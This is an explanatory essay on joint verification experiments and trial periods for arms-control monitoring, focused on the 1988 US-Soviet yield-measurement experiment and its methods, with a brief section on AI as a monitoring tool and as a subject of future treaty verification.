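# Joint Verification Experiments and Trial Periods for Monitoring Technology

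## What is a joint verification experiment?

A joint verification experiment is a test of a monitoring method that rival states design and run together before any treaty relies on it. The name comes from the US–Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 (the JVE), in which scientists from both countries measured the force of two underground nuclear explosions, one at each side's test site. States have also rehearsed inspections, made trial reconnaissance flights and applied parts of treaties not yet in force. They do all this because a rival may not accept a monitoring instrument even if it works.

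### Monitoring and verification

Arms control specialists distinguish between *monitoring* and *verification*. Monitoring is the gathering of data about what another party does, by satellites, sensors or inspectors. Verification is a political judgement about whether that party is keeping an agreement. Ifft makes this distinction in *Witness for the Prosecution* and adds that inspection teams only monitor. They may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes their work in the field less confrontational and allows the political judgement to take into account evidence that the inspectors never saw.

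Several steps lie between an instrument reading and a charge of cheating. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* lists five components of a verification regime: treaty language, monitoring, analysis, evaluation and resolution. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) traces a dispute over a Soviet radar that went through all five. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed large early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward (treaty language). In the early 1980s the United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia (monitoring). The CIA doubted that it was part of a missile defence (analysis), but Washington still charged a violation (evaluation). Moscow first defended the site, then admitted the breach and returned to compliance (resolution).

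A joint experiment concerns monitoring and, to some extent, analysis. Each government still evaluates the data itself and reaches its own conclusion, because the US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear treaties set up no outside body to rule on disputes.

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A *missed violation* is a breach that passes as compliance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, once concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. A *false alarm* is compliance that the monitor reports as a breach. Ifft recalls Cold War enthusiasts who mistook earthquakes for nuclear tests and pipeline fires for attempts to blind satellites. Lowering a given instrument's alarm threshold reduces missed violations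 but increases false alarms, so the parties have to decide which error they mind more.

No verification regime eliminates both errors, and governments have not insisted that one do so. The American standard has been to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Paul Nitze, defending a missile treaty before the Senate in 1988, claimed high confidence but said explicitly that it was not perfect.

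### Why a rival may refuse a method that works

A rival cannot check a laboratory's accuracy figures from outside, because they come from the laboratory's own tests at its own site. Even a shared and public method can leave too much doubt. In 1963 seismology could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year as a supplement, and the Soviets offered three. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that seismologists did not set either number. Each was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests.

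Both sides in an inspection fear tampering. In arms control, the *host* is the party whose site or object is examined, and the *inspector* is the party that examines it. *Authentication* assures the inspector that an instrument is what it appears to be and that its readings are genuine. *Host certification* assures the host that the same instrument is safe near its equipment and reveals no more than the parties agreed. These needs conflict, because the longer the host keeps a device to take it apart and look for hidden transmitters, the less reason the inspector has to trust it afterwards.

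Inspection also carries a risk of spying, because access that reassures an inspector can reveal where the host would be vulnerable in a later war. According to a Cold War study from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States saw promises to disarm without adequate control as empty gestures, while the Soviet Union saw attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as close to espionage. This conflict can be eased somewhat, because judging compliance usually requires less information than an intelligence service would want. A method that collects only the necessary information is easier to accept, which is why a White House statement of September 1988 praised the "nonintrusiveness" of its preferred way of measuring explosions as well as its effectiveness (Reagan Library, 1988).

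Finally, the parties may have a method but no agreed procedures for using it. They still have to decide how much notice the host gets, where the sensor goes, who keeps the data and what happens if a cable breaks. These questions can delay a treaty for years. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the long delay in ratifying the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped the size of underground tests, to disagreement over verification procedures.

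### Four ways to try out monitoring

States can try out monitoring in several ways before they depend on it. These differ in what each side learns and what it risks.

In a **one-sided demonstration**, one state plans and runs the test, and the others watch or read the report. The state in charge may learn a lot, but its rivals learn only what it chooses to show them, under conditions it picked, so they can discount the result. Little is at stake because no other state has taken part or promised anything. For example, on 9 February 1989 West Germany inspected one of its own chemical plants to find out whether the draft chemical weapons treaty gave inspectors practicable criteria for checking that a plant was not making weapons. It then sent its *Report on a National Trial Inspection* (1989) to the other negotiating states.

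In a **joint experiment**, both sides help design the test and see the results first-hand. In 1988, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*, American and Soviet teams brought their own equipment to both explosions to compare their methods. Each side can learn how well the other's method performs and how much that method reveals about its own activities. The risks are also higher, because the host lets a rival's specialists into a sensitive site, and a poor result may weaken the case for a method that one government has publicly backed.

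A **mock inspection** comes later in the process, when the rules mostly exist, and tests whether people can follow them. The participants play inspector and escort, usually with colleagues or allies on the other side. They learn how ready they are and find gaps in the procedures, but they learn little about an adversary. A mistake does almost no harm, since the team can correct it on the spot. In May 1991 a nine-person American team arrived at a French airfield, turned down the formal lunch its hosts had prepared, and counted the equipment covered by the new treaty on conventional forces in Europe, with two groups checking the same ground. The history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency on the Federation of American Scientists website says the team deliberately made things hard for the French escorts. At the next site the escorts limited access and photography much more aggressively, within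 the rules.

Escorts also have to practise refusing to answer questions about things the treaty does not cover. During a dry run at an American missile depot in 1988, a Soviet reporter asked where the nuclear warheads were. A colonel replied that the treaty did not cover warheads and that he was not obliged to discuss them, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*.

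A **trial period** is a time when the parties practise monitoring under treaty-like rules, but no finding has legal consequences. Unlike a single experiment, it repeats the monitoring, so each side sees how the method performs on ordinary days and how the other side acts as a host. However, the parties exchange real information, and an awkward discovery can still do political damage. The US-Soviet *Agreement on Principles of Implementing Trial Verification and Stability Measures* (1989) provided for a trial period to run while the two countries were still negotiating a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons.

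*Provisional application* of a signed treaty is one of the more binding arrangements in this category. The signatories put selected provisions into effect before the whole treaty enters into force. They did this with the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory, and they also flew trial flights before it entered into force. Closely related provisions could be treated differently. FAS's *Article XIII*, part of a commentary on the treaty, notes that the rules for submitting and reviewing lists of flight personnel applied provisionally, while the duty to give those people visas did not.

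Official names are an unreliable guide to these categories. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a "bilateral verification experiment" for chemical weapons. FAS's *Wyoming Memorandum of Understanding* records that the first phase consisted of data exchanges and visits, and that each country carried out five inspections in the second phase, in 1994. The second phase looks more like a short trial period than an experiment. Mock inspections can also fall outside their usual category. FAS's *Eastern Mock Inspections* describes American officers planning rehearsals in Russia with Soviet counterparts in December 1991.

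### Adoption lag

*Adoption lag* is the time from when a monitoring method becomes technically usable to when rival parties rely on it. It has four parts, and a trial affects some more than others.

*Technical acceptance* is the time it takes for specialists on both sides to believe a method's stated accuracy. In August 1988, the White House said it hoped to provide the Soviet Union with the information needed to accept routine American use of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988), a method that estimates an explosion's *yield*, the energy it releases, from how fast the shock wave crushes a buried cable.

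*Procedures* take time to negotiate even when nobody disputes the instruments. For the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, the American and Soviet governments spent three months bargaining over detailed inspection guidelines. American escorts would have 16 hours' notice before a Soviet team landed, and nine hours to take the team to whichever site it then named.

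*Trained people and equipment* are easy to overlook. On 8 February 1988, the American inspection agency for the INF Treaty consisted of 40 service members and two civilians in a large vacant office. FAS's *Critical Months, Intense Preparations* reports that some experts expected inspections to begin in less than 90 days. Before then, the agency had to recruit and train inspectors and escorts, buy equipment, set up field offices and hold rehearsals. The Russian course that most of its linguists later took lasted 27 weeks, more than twice those 90 days. Inspections began around the start of July. The Los Angeles Times (1989) later reported that the complexity of some monitoring instruments had led to delays.

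*Political and legal approval* can take longer than everything else. The Treaty on Open Skies dates from 24 March 1992 but entered into force only on 1 January 2002, according to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*. It first needed 20 ratifications, including those of certain named states such as Russia, and better cameras would not have sped these up. Canada ratified it within four months and Belarus in November 2001, according to the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*.

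These parts overlap, so the total lag is shorter than their sum. The American inspection agency was hiring while the Senate prepared its hearings. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in July 1991, they also signed side agreements on the early exhibition of weapons and the early exchange of inspectors' names, so some preparation could begin before the treaty took effect. FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements* lists both agreements.

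A trial can plausibly shorten the time needed for technical acceptance, writing procedures and training staff. It is much less clear whether a trial speeds up approval, which may take up most of the time. Panda and McKeon argue in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) that the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification have been political, both at home and abroad. Podvig and Woolf say that most experts regard the INF Treaty and START as results of better US–Soviet relations rather than causes of them. If so, a successful trial may also be a result of better relations.

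Technical groundwork can still help. Podvig and Woolf also find that technical solutions have sometimes made serious disputes politically easier to settle, provided that both sides wanted a settlement. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear monitoring systems followed weaker ones. The superpowers, for example, accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted them for long-range missiles, where more was at stake. Modest precedents may have made demanding ones easier to accept, but an improving political climate would explain this sequence just as well.

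### Two different roles for AI

AI is relevant to this subject in two ways, which call for different trials. A 2026 FAS report on AI and nuclear weapons similarly distinguishes between using AI tools to reduce nuclear risks and applying nuclear-age lessons to AI.

*AI-based monitoring* is the use of an AI system to collect or interpret evidence about compliance with any agreement. A model that searches satellite images for undeclared missile launchers is an example. Because AI is the monitoring instrument, a rival will raise the familiar questions of how often the model errs on images unlike those it was trained on, and whether its developers could have trained it to overlook something. AI also increases concern about spying. Daley expects better AI analysis of the same data both to improve detection and to let the inspector infer more about matters outside the agreement.

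*AI agreement verification* means checking compliance with rules on how AI is developed or used. The rules apply to AI, but checking them can be as simple as having an inspector count chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the computation used to train a model, checked in part by tracking specialised AI chips. Daley considers a less restrictive agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, start one step earlier, with how to turn broad policy goals into concrete claims that can be checked. The host in such an agreement would be protecting software and data, and Baker expects users of AI chips to resist verification because they fear spying and sabotage.

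The 1988 experiment already serves as a precedent in this debate. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) opens with it as a case of rivals working together on a dangerous technology. How well the precedent applies depends on whether AI is the monitoring tool or the subject of the agreement. It can be both, as when an AI system reads data-centre logs to check a limit on training, and the term *AI-based verification* covers both roles. After the historical cases, later sections discuss AI-based monitoring and then AI agreement verification.

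## How did the United States and the Soviet Union test yield measurement together in 1988?

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismic stations around the world could easily detect an explosion of that size and tell that it was nuclear, but measuring its yield was harder. American seismologists had to judge whether a large Soviet test had released 140 or 200 kilotons without visiting the site and with almost no Soviet explosions of known yield for comparison.

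The two governments negotiated the treaty intending to rely mainly on seismology, which the Nixon and Ford administrations considered accurate enough. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), both administrations reasoned that the United States would notice a sustained programme of oversized tests, and that an occasional one would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration disagreed, and from 1983 it pressed for routine use of CORRTEX, the buried-cable method. Soviet negotiators emphasised seismic methods and wanted talks on a complete test ban, according to *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988). Seismic methods would also help verify such a ban because they can detect a secret test, whereas CORRTEX works only if the host announces the explosion and lets the inspector put a cable beside it.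 Critics therefore suspected Washington of using CORRTEX to put off a complete ban.

### Estimating yield from ground waves

Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They first work out the explosion's magnitude, usually from P waves, the compression waves that travel through the body of the Earth and normally reach a station first. For each station they calculate

M = log₁₀(A/T) + C

where A is the largest peak-to-peak ground movement in the first few seconds, in nanometres, T is the length of one wave cycle at that point, in seconds, and C compensates for the way P waves change in strength with distance. They then average M over many stations, because the geology under any one of them can strengthen or weaken the signal.

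The second step converts magnitude into yield (Y, in kilotons) with a formula fitted to past explosions of known yield:

M = a + b log₁₀ Y + bias correction

The US government kept its values of a and b secret, but academic seismologists derived their own. For the Soviet test area at Shagan River in Kazakhstan, part of the Semipalatinsk site, *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) gives M = 4.48 + 0.79 log₁₀ Y, which already includes the site's correction. By this formula, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 6.20 and a 300-kiloton explosion 6.44. Doubling the yield adds less than a quarter of a unit, so a small error in magnitude causes a large error in the estimated yield.

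The bias correction caused most of the trouble. American formulas were based on explosions in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The upper mantle beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy of P waves, whereas the mantle beneath Kazakhstan is cooler and lets more through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. The correction is mainly for this difference in the mantle, though the rock immediately around the bomb also matters. The error could be large. The Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for LONGSHOT, a 1965 American test in Alaska with an announced yield of 80.

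A typical correction for the Soviet site was 0.35 magnitude units. By Sykes's formula, a 150-kiloton test there, which the treaty allowed, would look like one of about 415 kilotons without the correction and 250 kilotons with only half of it.

Soon after the 150-kiloton limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that a correction was necessary, but it recommended only about half the value that the seismic data suggested. The panel wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, so it accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer violations. The government raised the correction several times over the following decade, but Van der Vink and Paine blame the failure to adopt the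 right value for Washington's repeated accusations of "likely" Soviet violations between 1981 and 1990.

The seismic evidence for those accusations was weak. *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, reproduced calculations by Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions at the Kazakh site from 1976 to 1986. With a correction of 0.35, the estimated yields averaged 149.7 kilotons, and the highest was 161. With a smaller correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but the same method put about as many American tests over it.

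### What a "factor of two" means

American officials usually described seismic estimates as accurate to within "a factor of two". For an explosion with a true yield of 150 kilotons, this means that 95 per cent of estimates will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and over half between 118 and 190. In 1974 the phrase had referred to a 90 per cent range, which is equivalent to a factor of about 2.5 at 95 per cent, so Nixon's officials had accepted less accurate estimates than those Reagan's officials rejected.

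In 1987 a Defense Department witness told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", really be as large as 300. This assumed that the Soviets could use the whole range of error to cheat, although a 300-kiloton test would be estimated at 150 or less only about once in 40 attempts and was just as likely to be estimated at 600 or more. Lamb adds that the chance of two such tests both being estimated at 150 or less is one in 1,600.

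Lamb's figure assumes that the errors are random and independent. A wrong bias correction would shift every estimate at a site in the same direction, so a state that knew its rival was underestimating its tests could cheat repeatedly. This is a better argument for improving the measurements than the Defense Department's. The Office of Technology Assessment recognised it and advised that a treaty include provisions to reduce such uncertainty.

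Seismologists can reduce random errors by combining different kinds of wave. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = exp(ln K / √Z)

The logarithm appears because the errors multiply the yield instead of adding to it. Averaging Z independent errors divides their spread by √Z. For K = 2, the results are:

| Methods combined | Calculation | Combined factor |
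|---|---|---|
| 1 | exp(0.693 / 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | exp(0.693 / 1.414) | 1.6 |
| 3 | exp(0.693 / 1.732) | 1.5 |

The methods differed in accuracy at the Nevada site, where P waves alone gave a factor of 1.45. Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, gave 1.74, and the seismic moment, a measure based on surface waves, gave 2.13. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, reduced the factor to 1.33 by taking a weighted average of the three. Extending the formula above to weight each method by the inverse square of its ln K gives the same result.

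Averaging cannot remove a bias that affects the whole site, so the Office of Technology Assessment estimated a combined uncertainty factor of 1.5 to 1.6 for large explosions in Kazakhstan. To reduce it to 1.3, seismologists needed *calibration* data, meaning recordings of explosions at that site whose yields had been established by other means. The original treaty provided for an exchange of such data once both sides had ratified it. Because the United States had not ratified it, the American government did not receive data that would have helped settle its complaint until June 1988.

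### Measuring the shock wave with a buried cable

CORRTEX measures the explosion with an electrical cable in a second hole, the *satellite hole*, that engineers drill about ten metres from the shaft that holds the bomb. Before the test, they lower the cable to slightly below the bomb's depth. A recorder on the surface sends pulses down the cable every 10 to 90 microseconds. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Each pulse bounces back from the lowest intact point, and its travel time gives the length of cable remaining.

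Geometry then gives the radius of the shock wave. If d is the sideways distance from the bomb to the cable, L₀ the length of cable down to the point where the crushing starts, and L(t) the length left at time t, then

R(t) = √(d² + (L₀ − L(t))²)

The last step uses an empirical rule, the Los Alamos formula, to find the yield that best fits these measurements:

R = 6.29 Y^(1/3) × (t / Y^(1/3))^0.475

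with R in metres and t in milliseconds. It works only for a short time, during which the type of rock happens to make little difference to the radius. For a 150-kiloton explosion this is roughly from 0.5 to 2.7 milliseconds, while the shock wave expands from 11 to 24 metres. Lamb notes that physicists did not fully understand why this favourable period exists. They knew from experience that it did, for a set of rocks found mostly in Nevada, and they knew of other rocks for which it did not.

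In the formula, yield is proportional to the radius R raised to the power of about 5.7, so a small error in the cable's position causes a large error in the yield estimate. When the shock wave is 17 metres out, an error of one metre, or about 6 per cent of the radius, changes the estimate by a third, or 50 kilotons. The bomb and the cable are some 650 metres underground, so surveyors have to track both holes with laser or gyroscopic instruments. A cable that wanders inside its hole makes the shock wave seem faster and the explosion larger.

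Choosing which milliseconds to use is another source of error. Piledriver, an American test in granite, had an announced yield of 62 kilotons. Analysts who averaged all the estimates from a 4.5-millisecond stretch of data got 110 kilotons, with individual estimates from 45 to 175. A narrower window gave 60, almost exactly right. However, the correct window depends on the yield, which is the quantity the analysts want to find, so they have to guess, calculate and adjust. Experience with similar rock helps them do this, and in 1988 the Americans had none at Soviet sites. (The Piledriver data came from an older cable technique, because the government had classified all its CORRTEX data.)

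In August 1986 the State Department predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites, for explosions above 50 kilotons in types of rock where the United States had tested before. Van der Vink and Paine trace this prediction to four experiments with satellite holes in Nevada. About 100 other American tests had used CORRTEX with the cable in the bomb's own shaft. Lamb found no systematic review of the method's accuracy and reports that some scientists familiar with it expected a somewhat larger error.

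CORRTEX and seismology both infer yield from the movement of rock, and both depend on knowing the rock's properties, though officials also called only CORRTEX a "direct" measurement. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than seismology at a well-calibrated site, since both would have an uncertainty factor of about 1.3. Administration witnesses told Congress that the study was flawed. The committee asked for the technical evidence but never received any.

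CORRTEX also required much more cooperation. A long bomb canister can distort the shock wave, so the host has to accept limits on the size of its equipment and let the inspector check that it complies. Foreign specialists might spend ten weeks at the test site. Their cables could also pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion, which would reveal sensitive details of the bomb's design. The Americans had designed their recorder not to capture this information and could insist that Soviet equipment in Nevada meet the same condition. Much of the preparation for a joint test dealt with such matters.

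### Preparing the two explosions

In April 1987, after months of low-level talks, the Soviet government proposed joint experiments at both countries' test sites to compare the rival methods of measuring yield. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva that November, with weapons scientists from both sides helping the diplomats. In December, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in Washington to hold the Joint Verification Experiment.

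Twenty specialists from each country visited the other's test site in January 1988 to see how their counterparts worked, and drilling began in March. An April fact sheet in the archive of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes an airlift of equipment. At the Moscow summit at the end of May, the foreign ministers signed the agreement on how to conduct the experiment. With its annex, the agreement ran to 105 single-spaced pages.

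The agreement called for two explosions of between 100 and 150 kilotons, one in Nevada and one at Semipalatinsk. At each explosion, both sides could put cables in the bomb's shaft and in a satellite hole, and each side could use recordings from five designated seismic stations in either country. On 28 June the governments exchanged seismic recordings, geological data and yields for five earlier high-yield tests each.

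A change of plan weakened the experiment by removing an independent check on the yield. The Soviets had first proposed that each country supply the bomb for the explosion on the other's territory. The monitoring side would then have known the expected yield from the bomb's design, without relying on either method on trial. Instead, each country exploded its own bomb at its own site, and the two sides agreed to treat the cable reading from the bomb's shaft as the true yield for the experiment. They could then compare the satellite-hole and seismic estimates with a common standard. But they could not tell whether cable measurements in general were too high or too low, because the standard was itself a cable measurement.

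The seismic comparison was also uneven. At the American explosion, the Soviets reportedly collected data from seismic stations both near the test site and far from it. At the Soviet explosion, the US government had readings from its own distant stations but chose not to gather nearby seismic data, which Lamb attributes to its strong support for CORRTEX.

Private scientists were already filling some of this gap. In 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Scientists Call Blast Tests a Success* describes a separate trial in April 1988, in which Yevgeny Velikhov, an adviser to Gorbachev, stood by a seismograph in California as it picked up a conventional explosion 130 miles away in Nevada. The scientists wanted to show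 that seismology could support a complete test ban, which CORRTEX could not do.

### Working at each other's test sites

The American test, code-named Kearsarge, took place on 17 August 1988. Several dozen Soviet scientists came to Nevada, where they had their own equipment trailer and could watch the Americans use CORRTEX. That month, American and Soviet specialists also gathered around the bomb container at Semipalatinsk before crews lowered it into the ground. The Soviet test took place on 14 September.

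For many participants, the contact mattered more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, later said that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, recalled that an American at Semipalatinsk admitted having pictured Soviet people quite differently and concluded that "they are people just like us". He also said the two teams built trust step by step. These recollections come from an archive devoted to the cooperation that followed, so they may leave out participants who were less impressed. But Lamb heard much the same from participants in 1988, before the second explosion. They said they had been able to ask questions, get answers and settle concerns.

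### The Kearsarge readings

The American bomb had an expected yield of about 140 kilotons. The governments exchanged their data in Geneva on 30 August, and on 8 September the Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured a yield between 155 and 163 kilotons. The United States wanted to use CORRTEX to detect Soviet violations, but it had apparently recorded an American violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, using the method that American officials had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, as planned. Lamb, also relying on press reports, attributes the 140 figure to the American seismic network. Both networks may have produced it, but it was also the expected yield, and neither government released the readings behind it.

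The chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, insisted that the yield was clearly below the limit and that neither side had a problem with it. He was probably right. With an uncertainty factor of 1.3, a 140-kiloton explosion will produce a reading of 163 or more about one time in eight. If a country tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of unbiased readings will be above it, however precise the instrument. The treaty's negotiators had also foreseen that a bomb might exceed its planned yield, and a statement of understanding allowed for one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

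But the same reasoning applied to Soviet tests. Several had produced seismic readings somewhat above 150 kilotons, and American officials had counted those readings as evidence of likely violations, yet with Kearsarge they accepted that a high reading could come from a lawful test. Moreover, under the experiment's rules, the official yield was the cable reading from the bomb's shaft. If the two published figures came from the two holes, as van der Vink and Paine presume, the official yield was over the limit whichever figure belonged to the shaft.

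Kearsarge also raised a technical doubt about CORRTEX. The State Department claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.15 for the method in Nevada, where the Americans knew the rock. Lamb calculated that if the true yield was 140 kilotons, the chance of one reading above 160 was about one in 40, and the chance of one above 150 and another above 160 was about one in 300. The second figure probably overstates the problem, because it treats the two cables' readings as independent. Both cables measured the same explosion in much the same rock, so a single cause could have pushed both readings up. According to press reports, the Department of Energy responded by ordering a radiochemical measurement. This method estimates yield from the products of the nuclear reactions and has an uncertainty of only about 10 per cent, but it can reveal details of a bomb's design, so a host would not normally let a rival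 use it.

### The Semipalatinsk readings

The Soviet explosion caused less disagreement. According to a New York Times report cited by Sykes, the American cable measurement gave 115 kilotons and the Soviet one 122. Both were well below the limit, and they differed by about 6 per cent.

Independent seismologists reached similar results. Lynn Sykes and Göran Ekström put the yield at 113 kilotons in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988* (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, 1989). Their highest estimate, from surface waves, was 145 kilotons. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, used four stations within 750 kilometres of the test and obtained 118 kilotons from Lg waves. They applied a formula from Nevada without adjusting it for Kazakhstan.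 This would have caused a large overestimate with P waves, but Lg waves stay in the crust and largely avoid the hot mantle that distorts P-wave readings.

The agreement between the estimates of 113, 115, 118 and 122 kilotons is good evidence that seismology could match CORRTEX at this site. However, the estimates are for a single explosion, in a yield range that both sides knew in advance, and the cable measurements became public only through a newspaper.

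### Data the governments withheld

The official yields of the two explosions were still secret in 1991, as were those of the five earlier tests that each side had told the other about. Government specialists in both countries could use these yields to calibrate their methods, but outside scientists could not, although they had done much of the work on the bias correction and had the strongest reason to want an independent check.

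The United States seems to have blocked publication of the data. In a sworn statement for a freedom-of-information lawsuit, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council said that Viktor Karpov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, had told of the Soviets proposing to publish the data and the Americans refusing. A former US ambassador to the talks replied that the two sides had never agreed on a release, which does not contradict Karpov's account. The Department of Energy called the evidence of Soviet consent hearsay but refused to say what it knew about the Soviet position. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990, and the court dismissed the case after the Soviet Union broke up.

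In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many explosions at the Kazakh site from 1961 to 1972, which gave outside scientists another way to make progress. Van der Vink and Paine compared four of them with Lg waves recorded in Norway, and all four fell within the factor of 1.3 claimed for CORRTEX. Sykes then checked the published yields against a formula built from explosions elsewhere in the world. The largest ones fitted closely, so the Soviet figures were unlikely to be seriously wrong. By averaging P-wave and Lg estimates for 66 explosions above 10 kilotons, Sykes reached a typical uncertainty factor of 1.14. This figure measures how well the two kinds of wave agreed, so it would not show a bias common to both. The secret yields from 1988 would have been a good way to look for one.

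## Did the 1988 experiment speed up agreement or delay a wider test ban?

The two governments kept the experiment's yields secret, but they used the experience to write a new verification protocol for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed the protocol on 1 June 1990, less than two years after the explosions. Supporters of the experiment say it broke a deadlock that had kept the treaty unratified since 1974. Critics say the deadlock was largely artificial, and that arguing over how to measure large explosions helped Washington put off a ban on all nuclear tests. Both could be right, since the experiment may have sped up the protocol and also delayed a full ban.

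### What the 1990 protocol took from the experiment

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* describes the experiment as a step towards ratification. Comparing the methods was meant to make a protocol possible, and the protocol was meant to bring ratification, which "is exactly what happened". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also says the experiment's success led to ratification. The order of events fits this account. Bush sent the protocol to the Senate in June 1990, the Senate consented unanimously on 25 September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December.

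The protocol adopted both of the rival methods. Its text, in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1974), ties the inspecting country's rights to the planned yield of each test:

| Planned yield | What the inspecting country may do |
|---|---|
| Above 50 kilotons | Measure the yield with buried cables, seismic stations or both; if it does not use cables, inspect the site instead |
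| Above 35 and up to 50 kilotons | Inspect the site |
| 35 kilotons or less | Nothing on a routine basis |

An extra provision covered years with few large tests. If one country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other could put cables beside two of the first country's largest tests that year, whatever their size. From the sixth year, it could measure only one of these tests, and only if the testing country had held none above 50 kilotons that year. The provision's stated purpose was to build confidence in the protocol and improve each side's own monitoring.

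Inspectors could work at the test site around the clock, subject to the host's safety rules. Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, adds that they could collect rock samples and examine the bomb's container. They could also work at designated seismic stations in the host country. The protocol's definitions place the inspectors' cables in a satellite hole, whereas the 1988 teams had also put cables in the bomb's own shaft.

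The rules for unusual explosions combined cable and seismic measurements. Cable measurements depend on a simple layout of bomb and hole. If the host planned a large test with a different layout, the inspector could demand a *reference test*, an explosion with a standard layout that it could measure by cable. It would then compare the seismic signals from the two explosions and use the known yield of the reference test to estimate the yield of the other. The Office of Technology Assessment had recommended using CORRTEX this way in 1988, to calibrate seismology.

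The United States had pressed for access to Soviet tests for seven years, but it never got to use these rights. They applied only to tests at least 200 days after the treaty entered into force, which meant from late June 1991. The last Soviet test took place on 24 October 1990, according to van der Vink and Paine. American testing continued into 1992, so Moscow still had explosions to measure.

### How much credit the experiment deserves

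Talks on the protocol began in November 1987, before either explosion, and lasted until May 1990. The experiment succeeded but did not settle everything, and in June 1989, nine months after the explosion at Semipalatinsk, the negotiators were only starting their fourth round, according to the White House (1989). By comparison, Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat in the 1974 negotiations, recalls that the original treaty and its protocol took about three weeks.

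Soviet negotiators had also agreed to foreign observers long before 1988. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty of 1976 covered explosions for engineering work such as digging canals, and let specialists from the other side attend the largest ones. The 1988 experiment extended this access to weapons test sites, which was a bigger concession.

Verification was not always the obstacle to ratification. President Carter set both treaties aside because he wanted a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine explain that his officials feared a Senate debate in which opponents could attach conditions that would block the complete ban. A third of the senators plus one can defeat any treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* adds that a complete ban also had strong opponents within Carter's administration, and no such treaty emerged.

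The experiment probably still helped. The Reagan administration would not accept the treaty without CORRTEX, which nobody had tried on a rival's territory before 1988. After the experiment, the negotiators could draw on two cases in which crews had drilled the holes, protected the bomb's secrets and kept to a schedule.

The readings may have mattered less. Timerbaev cites a 2005 interview in which Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team, put the Nevada explosion at 180 kilotons, well above any figure published in 1988. Timerbaev adds that the Americans were upset and asked the Soviets not to discuss it in public. Mikhailov was speaking 17 years later, and his account conflicts with press reports from the time. If he was right, however, the two governments agreed on a protocol after the American explosion had substantially exceeded the limit, and they kept quiet about it.

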